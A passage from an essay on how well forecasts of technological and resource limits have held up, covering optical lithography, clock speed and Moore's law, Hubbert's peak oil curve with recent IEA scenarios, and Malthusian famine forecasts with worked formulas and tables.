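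2. The value of k was about 1.0.
3. Existing machines used light of 436 nanometers, or 0.436 microns, so they could print details of 0.436/0.167 = 2.6 microns.
4. Wavelengths much shorter than 240 nanometers would be impractical.
5. The limit was therefore 0.240/0.167 = 1.44 microns.

(Henderson calls the 240-nanometer light the "i-line," a name that normally means 365 nanometers, but her figure of 1.44 microns depends on 240.)

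The experts had a good reason for ruling out larger lenses. A wafer is never perfectly flat, so the image has to stay sharp for some distance above and below the surface. This distance is the *depth of focus*:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Enlarging the aperture shrinks the smallest detail a lens can print, but it shrinks the depth of focus faster. Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest detail. With k at 1.0, the largest aperture that meets this requirement is 0.5/3, or 0.167. The wavelength cancels out of the calculation, so changing the light source would not have allowed a larger aperture.

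Three of these numbers changed between 1977 and 1994. The machines of the 1970s focused light with curved mirrors, whose aperture was very hard to raise above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978. Lens design then improved quickly after the Japanese camera makers Nikon and Canon entered the business, although the experts had considered it a mature science.

Chipmakers also learned to work with a shallower depth of focus, and by 1994 the best of them needed one only about equal to the smallest detail. The same calculation then allowed an aperture of 0.5, which lowered the limit to 0.48 microns at a wavelength of 240 nanometers. Better resists and tighter control of the process reduced k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 under more controlled conditions. With k at 0.5 the limit was 0.24 microns, and Henderson reports a round figure of 0.2.

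The wavelength in this calculation is still 240 nanometers, so the sixfold improvement came entirely from the aperture and k, which the experts had treated as fixed. The formula was correct, but they had mistaken what lens makers and chip factories could do at the time for physical limits. They had expected machines using X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines were designed to print details of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they would have needed to print details of about 0.1 microns to replace optical machines.

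Henderson concludes that nobody can work out a technology's limits from its physics alone, because those limits also depend on its components, its users and the technologies around it. Her argument is persuasive for lithography, but she chose to study lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, and a technology that reached its predicted limit on schedule could have led her to a different conclusion.

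In 1994, experts made nearly the same forecast again. They put the new limit at about 200 nanometers (0.2 microns), which, at the industry's rate of progress, implied that optical lithography would lose its place at the leading edge within three or four years. A few years later, when the finest commercial chips had details of 250 nanometers, *Photonics Will Assist Next Lithography Tool* (Hand) reported that the industry expected one or two more generations from optical lithography, down to 130 nanometers. *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* (Hogan 2002) reported that by the end of 2002 optical machines were routinely printing lines finer than 200 nanometers. Moore told Scientific American, in *Gordon E. Moore*, that the industry had pushed optics further than he would ever have imagined.

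The industry then moved to a wavelength of 193 nanometers and put water between the lens and the wafer, which allowed a numerical aperture above 1, the limit in air. When that was not enough, manufacturers printed the finest layers in two passes, each with half of the pattern. Mack's article describes these as stopgaps while the industry waited for extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of about 13 nanometers. EUV machines were supposed to arrive as early as 2004, but chipmakers were still waiting for them in 2015.

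EUV eventually went into production. Around the end of 2023, the Dutch company ASML shipped Intel the first of a new type of EUV machine with a larger aperture, at a reported price of $275 million. The Rayleigh formula still applies to EUV machines, so whether they marked the end of optical lithography is partly a matter of definition. If they did, the end came about three decades later than the skeptics of 1977 expected, and the skeptics were wrong about what would replace it.

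This run of failed predictions comes closer than any other evidence in the history of Moore's law to showing that the trend was sturdier than it looked. Skeptics named specific obstacles, and engineers repeatedly overcame them, but partly by using up the improvement that the formula allowed. They raised the numerical aperture from 0.167 to its limit in air, then past that limit by using water, which has its own limit. For a single exposure of evenly spaced lines, k cannot fall below 0.25. Much less improvement remains possible today than the sixfold gain that skeptics overlooked in 1977.

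### The stall in clock speed

For thirty years, transistors got faster as they got smaller. A processor's *clock speed* is the number of steps it takes per second. The Motorola 6800 of 1974 ran at 1 megahertz, or a million steps a second, according to Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015). Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz, or 3,800 megahertz, in November 2004, which works out to growth of about 32 percent a year.

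Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, had explained how chips could speed up without overheating. Suppose a manufacturer reduces every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage that drives it, to 70 percent of the old value:

- The transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7).
- It can switch about 1.4 times as fast.
- Its power is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), the square of the voltage and the switching speed. The capacitance also falls to 70 percent, so the power falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half.
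- Half the power in half the area produces the same heat per square millimeter as before.

Each generation of chips could therefore have twice as many transistors, all of them faster, without running hotter. Moore called this an exception to Murphy's law, because "by making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously."

Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage, which became impractical in the early 2000s. As transistors shrank below 100 nanometers, current leaked through them even when they were switched off, and engineers had to keep the voltage up to limit the leakage. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses about as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.4, the changes in capacitance, voltage squared and frequency). Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimeter doubles with every generation.

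In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted processors with a clock speed of 30 gigahertz and 10 billion transistors by 2010. The forecast was reasonable as an extrapolation, since clock speeds had been doubling nearly every 18 months for about 15 years, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). From 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, three more doublings at that rate would have reached 30 gigahertz by mid-2009, but the clock speeds of standard commercial processors did not double even once in the following ten years. Gelsinger's transistor forecast came closer, with the largest processors reaching 8 billion transistors by 2015.

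The growth of clock speed stalled by any reasonable test. In 2002 the trend was 28 years old, and Gott's formula, which uses only a trend's age, would have given it a 78 percent chance of lasting until 2010. One stall does not refute a 78 percent forecast, but Intel had better evidence in its own laboratories. In 1999 Fred Pollack, one of its research directors, had shown a chart that compared the heat processors gave off per unit area with that of a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. A forecaster would have learned more by asking how Intel would deal with that heat than by counting the years of growth.

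Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. This helps with work that a program can divide among them, but much less with work that it has to do in sequence.

### Waves in chip density

Even the growth in transistor numbers looks less steady when examined closely. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, point out that a manufacturer can put more transistors on a chip by making the chip bigger. To isolate progress in shrinking transistors, they measured density in transistors per square millimeter, using the densest product of each year from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013.

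They first fitted the standard model of steady exponential growth with one change of rate. In this model, density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterward, compared with Moore's 12 and 24 months for the number of components. But the model fitted badly, with long runs of points on the same side of the line.

A series of six S-curves fitted better. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. The waves reached their midpoints in about 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to particular inventions, such as a new kind of transistor in the 1960s and lithography with ultraviolet lasers in the 1990s.

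More complicated models almost always fit better, so the comparison used a score that penalizes extra parameters, with lower scores being better. Steady growth scored −26, two large S-curves −40 and six small ones −46. These scores are good evidence against perfectly steady growth. The number of S-curves is less certain, because six curves with three parameters each are a lot to estimate from about fifty years of annual data.

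If the waves are real, Moore's law went through several plateaus that would have looked like its end. A skeptic who announced a stall after three flat years would have been wrong whenever another wave followed, but a real stall would also have begun with three flat years. To tell a pause from a stall, a forecaster needs to watch the plateau for longer than the usual pause or know whether a new technique is ready to start the next wave.

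Burg and Ausubel also projected that density would level off after one or possibly two more waves. They found that transistors had been shrinking more slowly since about 2000, and they made the projection by fitting a larger S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves. They call this a speculative leap. The curve is fitted to six points, and for most of the period the data come from a single manufacturer.

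### Density, cost and speed in the 2020s

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that Moore's law was dead, and Gelsinger, by then the head of Intel, said it was "alive and well." SemiAnalysis' *A Century of Moore's Law* reports that Philip Wong of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had gone further and denied that it was even slowing. All three had a commercial interest in what they said. Intel and TSMC make chips and want customers to pay for each new generation, while Nvidia designs chips and has reason to say that better design now matters more than smaller transistors.

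Density is still growing, but chipmakers have to work harder for it. By the end of 2023 Gelsinger had conceded that doubling now took "closer to every 3 years," an admission that is credible because it went against his company's interest. Doubling every three years means growth of about 26 percent a year, compared with 41 percent at the two-year pace he had been promising. That is a marked slowdown, but the new pace is only slightly slower than the 33-month doubling that Burg and Ausubel found for Intel's density after the early 1970s.

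In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains why transistors cannot keep shrinking forever. A digital circuit only has to distinguish yes from no, which he compares to checking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. Engineers could keep halving the pile and still get an answer, but now the piles are down to a single grain. However, the names of chip generations make the limit seem closer than it is. On a "5-nanometer" chip, neighboring transistor gates are 48 nanometers apart and the wires are 36 nanometers apart. The industry's 2023 roadmap forecasts at least ten more years of shrinking, with stacked transistors adding to the density.

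The fall in cost per transistor has slowed. For decades the cost of processing a square centimeter of silicon hardly changed, so doubling the density halved the cost of each transistor. By 2015, Mack estimated, the cost per area had been rising by about 10 percent a year for a decade, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25 percent a year. Together, these rates still made transistors about 17 percent cheaper each year, but Mack warned that the decline might soon end.

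Hutcheson's 2025 announcement implies that transistors have stopped getting cheaper. If density doubles every three years, that happens once the cost per area rises by more than 26 percent a year. Hutcheson says costs are now rising faster than density because the manufacturing process has become so complex. If he is right, Moore's law has ended in the sense closest to Moore's original argument, which was about the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. His view deserves weight, but it is one analyst's judgment, and chipmakers have a strong incentive to dispute it.

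Clock speed has grown much more slowly since 2004. The 2023 roadmap put the maximum at 5 to 6 gigahertz because of heat. Even reaching 6 gigahertz would mean average growth of 2.4 percent a year over that period, compared with 32 percent a year before it.

Buyers of AI chips might not have noticed any of this. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reported that one of the company's chips could run AI models more than 1,000 times as fast as a chip from ten years earlier. Better manufacturing accounted for only a factor of 2.5. Simpler number formats contributed a factor more than six times as large, and other design changes contributed the rest. The Chip Letter cautions that these may be one-time gains, since engineers can't keep simplifying numbers indefinitely.

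### Did the industry make the forecast come true?

Moore's law may have lasted partly because people believed in it. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing roadmaps that set out what each part of the industry had to achieve, and by when. A company that made resists or lenses could see years ahead what its customers would need. Moore said in 1996 that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy," because any firm that didn't keep pace with it would fall behind its competitors. In 2002 Craig Barrett, then the head of Intel, called it "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into" (quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*).

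Competition had pushed chip makers to keep to the schedule even before the roadmaps. In the late 1970s only a few American companies made each kind of memory chip, so when they ran late, the whole generation was late. Japanese firms then entered the market with government support. In about 1980, most American makers had trouble with the next generation of memory. The Japanese firms released it on time, almost two years ahead of them, and took most of the sales. After that, a company that fell behind the expected pace risked losing its market.

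Kelly argues that belief cannot be the whole explanation, because similar trends began before anyone had noticed them. Magnetic storage density grew exponentially from 1956, about half a century before anyone named a law after the trend. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves showing an exponential fall in the cost of reading DNA, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence of such a trend. The inventor Ray Kurzweil traced exponential growth in calculations per $1,000 back to about 1900, through vacuum tubes and mechanical calculators. Kelly adds that belief has not produced the same growth everywhere, since batteries have not improved as fast as chips even though investors wanted them to.

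These examples show that a technology can improve exponentially without anyone aiming for it, but Kelly's own evidence suggests that expectations affected the pace. IBM increased the density of its hard disks by about 25 percent a year until competitors began to overtake it. In about 1990 IBM set a target of 60 percent, and by the late 1990s the industry was improving by more than 100 percent a year. Moore recalled that chipmakers shortened the time between generations from three years to two to get ahead of one another. Kelly concludes that the technology determines whether exponential growth is possible, and that money and competition affect how fast it happens. That is plausible, but he went looking for exponential trends and admits that most technical progress doesn't follow one.

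If expectations helped sustain Moore's law, its long survival is evidence of the industry's willingness to pay as well as of what physics allows. In 1968 a typical piece of equipment for Intel's factory cost $12,000. In 1995 Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years, and he worried more about the expense than about any technical barrier. He pointed out that if the industry kept growing at its old rate, it would make up 10 percent of the world economy by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. The Chip Letter estimates that chipmakers' revenue in 2023 was about a quarter of 1 percent of world output. To judge how long transistor density will keep rising, a forecaster should therefore ask who will pay for the next factory and what they expect to earn from it.

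Skeptical forecasts can affect the outcome too. Engineers may work on a problem because a roadmap warns about it, and the forecast may fail because they took it seriously. A warning can also fulfill itself. Henderson cites research on disk drives by the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who found that when a company decided a component had reached its limit, it moved its money to a rival technology and the component stopped improving. If the makers of lithography machines had all moved their money to X-rays in 1977, optical lithography might have stopped improving near 1.44 microns, and the forecast would have appeared to be based on sound physics.

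## Peak oil

Peak oil is the point at which oil production reaches its highest level and starts a lasting decline. The earth contains a finite amount of oil, which seems a much harder limit than the ones chip engineers kept getting around. Production therefore has to peak someday, but a forecast without a date can never be proved wrong. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, an American geologist at Shell, predicted when the peak would come.

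### Hubbert's curve

Deming (2023) explains in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* that Hubbert started from two axioms: oil production begins and ends at zero, and the area under the graph of yearly production equals all the oil people will ever recover. Many shapes satisfy both. Hubbert chose a single bell-shaped curve, which he drew by hand in 1956 and later based on the logistic equation. If the curve is symmetrical, production peaks when half of the recoverable oil is gone.

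In the logistic version, yearly production depends on three numbers:

production = r × Q × (1 − Q/U)

U is the total amount of recoverable oil, Q is the amount produced so far, and r is the rate at which production grows in the early years. As Q rises, r × Q increases, but the share of the oil still in the ground, 1 − Q/U, shrinks. Production is highest when Q is half of U. The time left until then is

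years to peak = ln((U − Q)/Q) / r

Suppose a country has produced 20 billion barrels so far, and r is 7 percent a year. The forecast then depends on the estimate of recoverable oil:

| Recoverable oil (billion barrels) | Years until the peak | Production in the peak year (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1.75 |
| 200 | 31 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 42 | 7 |

Doubling the recoverable oil doubles peak production but delays the peak by only about 11 years, because fast-growing production soon uses up the extra oil. This made the method attractive, since a poor estimate of the total had little effect on the predicted date. It also meant that a forecaster could get the date right with an estimate that was much too low.

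Hubbert estimated that the United States had 150 billion barrels of recoverable oil, which implied that production would peak in 1965. He knew that earlier estimates had tended to be too low, so he drew a second curve for 200 billion barrels. The extra 50 billion barrels, equal to eight fields the size of East Texas, moved the peak only to 1970. Deming thinks Hubbert considered the larger total an outer limit.

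### The American peak

American oil production peaked in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and then declined for 38 years. Admirers called Hubbert a prophet, but production in 1970 was nearly 20 percent above his forecast, as the energy scholar Vaclav Smil points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*. By 2000 it was 2.3 times the level on his symmetrical curve.

Production reached a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. Drillers then began extracting large amounts of oil from shale, a dense rock that holds oil too tightly for an ordinary well. The United States produced 4.0 billion barrels in 2018, more than in 1970, and 4.5 billion in 2019. According to Deming, the 2019 figure was more than 13 times what Hubbert had thought most likely for that year, and more than six times the figure on his higher curve. By the end of 2021 the country had produced 239 billion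 barrels in all, well past his outer limit.

Hubbert still deserves credit for the date. A 38-year decline is a stall by any reasonable definition, and he forecast it 14 years in advance. Someone with no theory, who thought a peak equally likely in each of the 50 years after 1956, would have put the chance of a peak from 1965 to 1970 at 12 percent. If the chance was 80 percent under Hubbert's theory, the 1970 peak favored the theory by a Bayes factor of almost 7. But a theory with a single peak almost rules out a new record 48 years later, so the 2018 record is stronger evidence against the theory than the 1970 peak was for it.

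The theory failed mainly because a single bell-shaped curve cannot produce a long decline followed by a higher peak. The low estimate of recoverable oil mattered less. In 1957 the economist Richard Gonzalez replied that the estimate of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low, and he cited a government figure of 300 billion. He was closer on the total, but even 300 billion barrels would have moved the peak of Hubbert's curve only to the late 1970s.

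As early as 1941, Hubbert wrote that oil production could have "one or more maxima," and in 1956 he discussed an example of each kind. Ohio's production had peaked in about 1896 and then slowly declined. Illinois's had peaked twice, and the second peak was about four times as high as the first because geologists had begun a new round of exploration with seismographs in 1937. Hubbert assumed that the whole country would follow Ohio. He gave no good reason for choosing it over Illinois, and in 2019 Ohio itself produced more oil than it had in the 1890s.

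### Forecasts of a world peak

Hubbert also expected world production to peak, in either 1990 or 2000. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that world production could probably keep rising for another six or eight years. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère revived Hubbert's method in a *Scientific American* article, which predicted a peak shortly after 2000, according to Deming's summary. Smil writes that their circle favored 2000 or 2003. One of its members, Kenneth Deffeyes, put the peak on Thanksgiving Day, November 24, 2005.

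World oil production rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018. According to Smil, it set a record in every year of the period after 2005 except 2007, when it fell 0.2 percent, and 2009, when it fell 2.5 percent after the financial crisis. In 2018 it was nearly 14 percent higher than in 2005.

Campbell, Laherrère and Deffeyes all relied on Hubbert's approach, so their failed predictions count as little more than one failure. All three predictions were flawed because Hubbert's curve leaves out prices.

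When oil runs short, its price goes up. Drilling then becomes profitable in more places, which increases the amount of recoverable oil. Drivers and factories also use less, so the oil lasts longer. Between 1977 and 2018, world production grew only about 1.1 percent a year on average.

Slow growth also makes the estimate of recoverable oil matter much more. Suppose the country in the example holds its production steady at 1.12 billion barrels a year, the level the formula gives now if it has 100 billion barrels in total. With that total, it will have used half its oil in 27 years. With 200 billion barrels, it will take 71 years. Doubling the oil delays the halfway point by 44 years, compared with 11 when production was growing fast. Forecasters who underestimated the world's oil could no longer count on fast growth to keep their dates about right.

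New extraction methods also increased the amount of recoverable oil. A company drills down to the shale, turns the drill sideways to follow it, and pumps in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock so that the oil can flow. Much of the growth in world production after 2005 came from American wells of this kind. Hubbert had considered better recovery methods in 1956, but he expected them only to slow the decline after the peak.

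The third mistake was to treat the estimate of recoverable oil as a measurement of the earth. The amount of oil underground is fixed, for practical purposes, but how much people can recover depends on what they know how to do and what they will pay. The geologist A. I. Levorsen told a United Nations conference in 1949 that estimates of undiscovered oil reflected the techniques of the time. He said the estimates had risen and would probably rise again, but Hubbert called part of Levorsen's reasoning "essentially metaphysical."

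Hubbert's reply to Levorsen shows how an expert can explain away a run of failures. He admitted that past estimates had usually been too low, "and often grossly so," but argued that they were not comparable to the newer ones because nobody had based them on a detailed inventory of the world's sedimentary rocks. Better data was a fair reason to trust the new estimates more. But geologists still could not count oil that nobody yet knew how to find or extract, which was the main cause of the earlier errors.

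### Was the theory partly right?

The theory did better in some regions. Campbell and Laherrère expected oil production in Britain and Norway to peak around 2000. Britain's peaked in 1999 and Norway's in 2001.

Yet these successes give little support to a forecast for the world, because the countries that peaked on schedule were a poor reference class for it. When one country's wells run down, its refineries can buy oil from abroad. American oil imports rose from 3.2 million to 6.2 million barrels a day in the few years up to 1973, according to Deming. A small producer's decline therefore has little effect on the world price and gives its oil companies little extra incentive to look harder at home. The world as a whole can't import oil, so if world production falls short, the price rises everywhere, and so does the reward for finding more oil or doing without it.

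In *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018), Bardi, a chemist who belonged to the peak oil movement, defends the theory. He concedes that the movement missed the date of the world peak and misjudged unconventional oil, from sources such as shale and tar sands. Otherwise, he says, the theory's predictions were correct and its warning was valuable. He thinks economists and politicians rejected it because they could not accept that depletion might limit growth.

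Bardi has a point about timing, because people were dismissing peak oil by the mid-2000s, before the record could settle the matter. But some of them had good reasons. In 2006 Smil forecast that conventional oil would become a less important source of energy, and that very large volumes of both conventional and unconventional oil would stay on the market through the first half of the century. That forecast has held up well so far. Bardi's two exceptions, the date and the supply, cover most of what the world forecast was about. The forecast was still right that oil is finite, but Hubbert's critics did not deny that.

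Deming goes too far the other way when he concludes that a single curve had little or no predictive value. Hubbert's curve correctly predicted the direction of American production for several decades. Deming also spends much of his article on Hubbert's politics. In the 1930s Hubbert helped found technocracy, a movement that wanted technical experts to run the economy in place of markets. This may help explain why he left prices out of his model, but the omission is equally serious whatever his politics. Deming argues more convincingly that Hubbert ignored the Illinois record, which was available to him.

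### Leaving out unconventional oil

Some people defend the world forecast by excluding unconventional oil. On an index where world production in 2005 is 100, production in 2018 was 114. If unconventional oil made up 5 of the 100 and 20 of the 114, to use invented shares, conventional production would have fallen from 95 to 94, and a forecast of a peak in 2005 would count as correct.

It is fair to exclude unconventional oil when scoring a forecast if the forecaster excluded it in advance. Campbell and Laherrère limited their 1998 forecast to conventional oil, so it should be scored on that measure. Someone who predicted a peak in "oil" and added "conventional" only after the shale boom isn't entitled to that narrower measure.

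Excluding unconventional oil from a forecast, even in advance, makes the forecast less useful. People cared about the peak because of what they thought would follow it. Smil quotes L. F. Ivanhoe, another member of the movement, who expected an "economic implosion," and describes an engineer's theory that declining oil production would return humanity to hunting and gathering. Those predictions depended on how much fuel people would have. A car runs just as well on gasoline made from shale oil, so a peak in conventional oil alone gives no reason to expect a shortage.

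The more new sources a defender excludes, the less the forecast rules out. By the same method, someone could have said in 1940 that Illinois had already passed its peak in conventional oil, meaning oil that prospectors found without seismographs. If "conventional" means whatever the industry knew how to produce when the forecaster was writing, the forecast is only that output from old methods will eventually decline, which is true of most industries, including thriving ones. Defenders of Moore's law similarly kept changing what the law was about, but they were protecting a forecast of growth.

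### A peak in demand

Since about 2020 the argument has mostly been about a different kind of peak, in which production falls because people want less oil. This has happened to other fuels, including anthracite, a hard coal, whose production in Pennsylvania closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve. The state still has plenty of anthracite, and production fell because customers stopped buying it. A forecaster who had applied Hubbert's method there would have predicted the decline correctly but wrongly attributed it to depletion.

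The best-known projections of oil demand come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organization of mostly oil-importing countries, in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. In the 2024 edition, demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios. The 2025 edition moved the peak to around 2030 in the scenario based on governments' stated policies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also brought back a scenario that includes only policies already in force. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* reports that the Trump administration had pressed the agency before this change. In that scenario, demand keeps rising through 2050, from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025).

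Then, in 2026, war between Iran and the United States and Israel disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. In October the IEA expected world supply to average 100.7 million barrels a day for the year, 5.8 million less than in 2025, and demand to fall by 2.6 million (Chapman, *Energy agency lowers world oil demand forecast for the year*, 2026). The oil was still in the ground and the problem was getting it to market, but a chart of production alone could have suggested that the peak had arrived. By October supply had recovered to 105.4 million barrels a day and exceeded demand for the first time since the war began (Xinhua, *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4*, 2026).

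The crisis may matter more for demand. The 2026 edition of the *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, includes a new case in which governments respond to the disruption by moving faster to electricity and more efficient machines. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* reports that demand in this case falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050. Under stated policies, it is just over 101 million in 2035, about the same as in 2024. Carbon Brief's *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history'* (Evans, 2026) reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before, so the IEA does not treat the crisis by itself as enough to cause a steep decline.

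None of these scenarios can be counted directly as a success or failure. *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) quotes a statement by Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, that none of them are forecasts. Each shows what would follow from certain policies. If demand is still rising in 2040, a critic will have to show that governments carried out their stated policies before calling that scenario wrong.

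### Would falling demand prove the earlier forecasters right?

If world oil production peaks around 2030 because drivers have switched to electric cars, Hubbert's defenders could say that he was right about the peak and only 30 or 40 years early. I don't think he would deserve much credit, because the date would be far off and most of the other things he and his followers expected would not have happened.

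If depletion causes the peak, oil is scarce and expensive, and producers pump whatever they can still reach. If falling demand causes it, prices are likely to be low, and much recoverable oil stays in the ground because demand is too low. The area under the production curve is then smaller than the recoverable total, which contradicts Hubbert's second axiom. A country that expects depletion might save its oil to sell later at a higher price, while a country that expects falling demand should sell while there are still buyers.

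Similarly, if the port's traffic had stalled because an inland factory closed, a tally would count that as a success for the harbor engineer Ines, but a merchant would have no more reason to trust her next report on silt than her last one.

The Hormuz crisis gives Bardi a somewhat stronger case. According to The Jerusalem Post, Birol said that many countries now see electricity as a way to produce energy at home instead of importing it. If that leads them to give up oil, worries about supply will have helped cause the fall in demand, and the peak oil movement did warn that depending on oil was dangerous. But the danger in 2026 came from a war rather than from depletion. And if countries do switch to other energy sources, they will be doing what the movement's gloomier members thought they could not do in time.

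The failed forecasts of depletion are therefore weak evidence against a peak in demand. Someone who dismisses the idea because "people have been predicting peak oil since the 1950s" is counting failed forecasts about supply. The price of electric cars, the policies of large importers and the IEA's forecasting record, which includes years of underestimating solar power, are much better evidence.

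## Malthusian forecasts of famine and scarcity

Forecasts of peak oil concerned one resource, but the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus had made a broader argument about food in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He was answering the philosophers William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected human life to keep improving. Malthus argued that after any improvement, population would grow until people were about as poor as before.

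### Malthus's model

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, express the argument in two equations. The first gives the income of each worker:

income per worker = (A × X / L)ᵅ

X is the amount of land, A is the level of technology and L is the number of workers. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so adding workers to the same land always lowers income per worker. The other equation gives the size of families:

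surviving children per adult = γ × income / ρ

Here γ is the share of income that parents spend on children, and ρ is the cost of raising one child. The model gives each child a single parent, so the population holds steady when every adult has one surviving child, which happens when income equals ρ/γ. Technology does not appear in this formula, so an improvement such as a better plow cannot make people richer in the long run.

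Suppose that α is 0.5, that population and income both start at 100, and that a new plow doubles A:

| Generation | Population | Income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plow | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 141 |
| 2 | 141 | 119 |
| 3 | 168 | 109 |
| 4 | 183 | 104 |
| Eventually | 200 | 100 |

The first generation is much better off and has more children, who have to share the same land. In the end there are twice as many people, and they are as poor as their ancestors. A plague has the opposite effect. The Black Death left more land for each survivor, so incomes rose until the population recovered.

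Poor diets and disease can keep death rates high in ordinary years, so Malthus's model doesn't depend on famine, even though people associate him with it. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) reviews the historical evidence and concludes that famine was probably not the main check on population. Famines that doubled the death rate for two years or more seem to have been rare.

### How well the model fits the past

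If Malthus was right, countries with better technology before the Industrial Revolution should have had denser populations but similar incomes. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured a country's technology mainly by how long its inhabitants had been farming, since an early start gave a society more time to develop writing, metalworking and cities.

The data for 1500 covered both population and income in 31 countries. A country that had been farming for 1 percent longer had a population about 1.3 percent denser, but its income per person was only 0.16 percent higher. A country with land that was 1 percent more productive had a population 0.58 percent denser and an income per person 0.04 percent higher. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar.

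Something else might explain why regions that took up farming early had denser populations. To check, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could have domesticated in prehistoric times. These species helped determine when farming began, but probably didn't affect population thousands of years later in any other way. In the 96 countries with suitable data, the estimated effect of early farming on population density became larger. Ashraf and Galor had too little data to repeat the check for income.

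With only 31 countries, the test can't show that technology had no effect on income. The margin of error allows an effect of up to about 0.4 percent, though even that is well below the best estimate for population.

The population figures have a more serious problem. They come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls most of its country estimates for years before 1500 "little more than guesses." McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. If they assumed that advanced societies had many people, they built part of Malthus's conclusion into the data. Ashraf and Galor note that the atlas's world and regional totals agree with other estimates, but their test compares countries, and the country figures could still be wrong even if the totals are right.

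Guinnane's criticism weakens this test more than it weakens the general picture. Living standards stagnated for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, and income per person rose about tenfold in the two centuries after it.

### A forecaster in 1798

A forecaster in 1798 who counted past cases would have sided with Malthus. Farming had begun about 100 centuries earlier, and no century since had brought a lasting rise in living standards for the world as a whole. The rule of succession puts the chance that the next century would be the same at 101/102, or 99 percent. Godwin and Condorcet predicted such a rise, and anyone who had made that forecast in an earlier century would have been wrong.

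Malthus could also explain the long stagnation well, which most people who rely on a streak cannot do. His model stopped working because people eventually stopped having more children as they got richer. Without that change, income could not have risen tenfold, even with faster invention. If technology improved by 50 percent every generation, the model's population would grow at the same rate, and income would settle only 50 percent above its old level.

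A forecast based on counting past cases depends on when the count starts. Two forecasters in 1968 could both have counted correctly and still disagreed about whether living standards would keep rising. One who started with the first farmers would have found that about 98 of the last 100 centuries had brought no lasting improvement. One who started in 1800 would have found 168 years of growth, which Gott's formula gives a 94 percent chance of lasting at least ten more years. To choose between these counts, a forecaster needs a reason to think that the world of 1968 was more like the 19th century than the Middle Ages, and falling birth rates in rich countries were a good one.

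### The famine forecasts of the 1960s

In the 1960s the world's population was growing faster than ever before, and several writers predicted famine within a few years. The agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, put the date in the title of their 1967 book, *Famine 1975!* They expected hunger across much of the poor world and proposed that the United States stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India.

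Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the book sold millions of copies and made him a celebrity. An unsigned profile on the book-trading site PaperBackSwap quotes his forecast about India and a version of his opening lines that extends the deadline from the 1970s to the 1980s.

Readers can check these forecasts against the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024), which lists the famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people and gives an estimated death toll for each. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) cites World Bank figures for the world death rate.

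| Forecast | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paddock brothers, 1967 | "Famine 1975!" | Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and the Sahel killed about 1.8 million people around 1974, but most poor countries escaped |
| Ehrlich, 1968, on the 1970s | "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" | Great famines killed about 3.3 million |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate" | The rate did not rise again until 2020, after last rising in 1964 |
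| Ehrlich, on India | "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980" | India had grown by about that much by the early 1980s, with no great famine |

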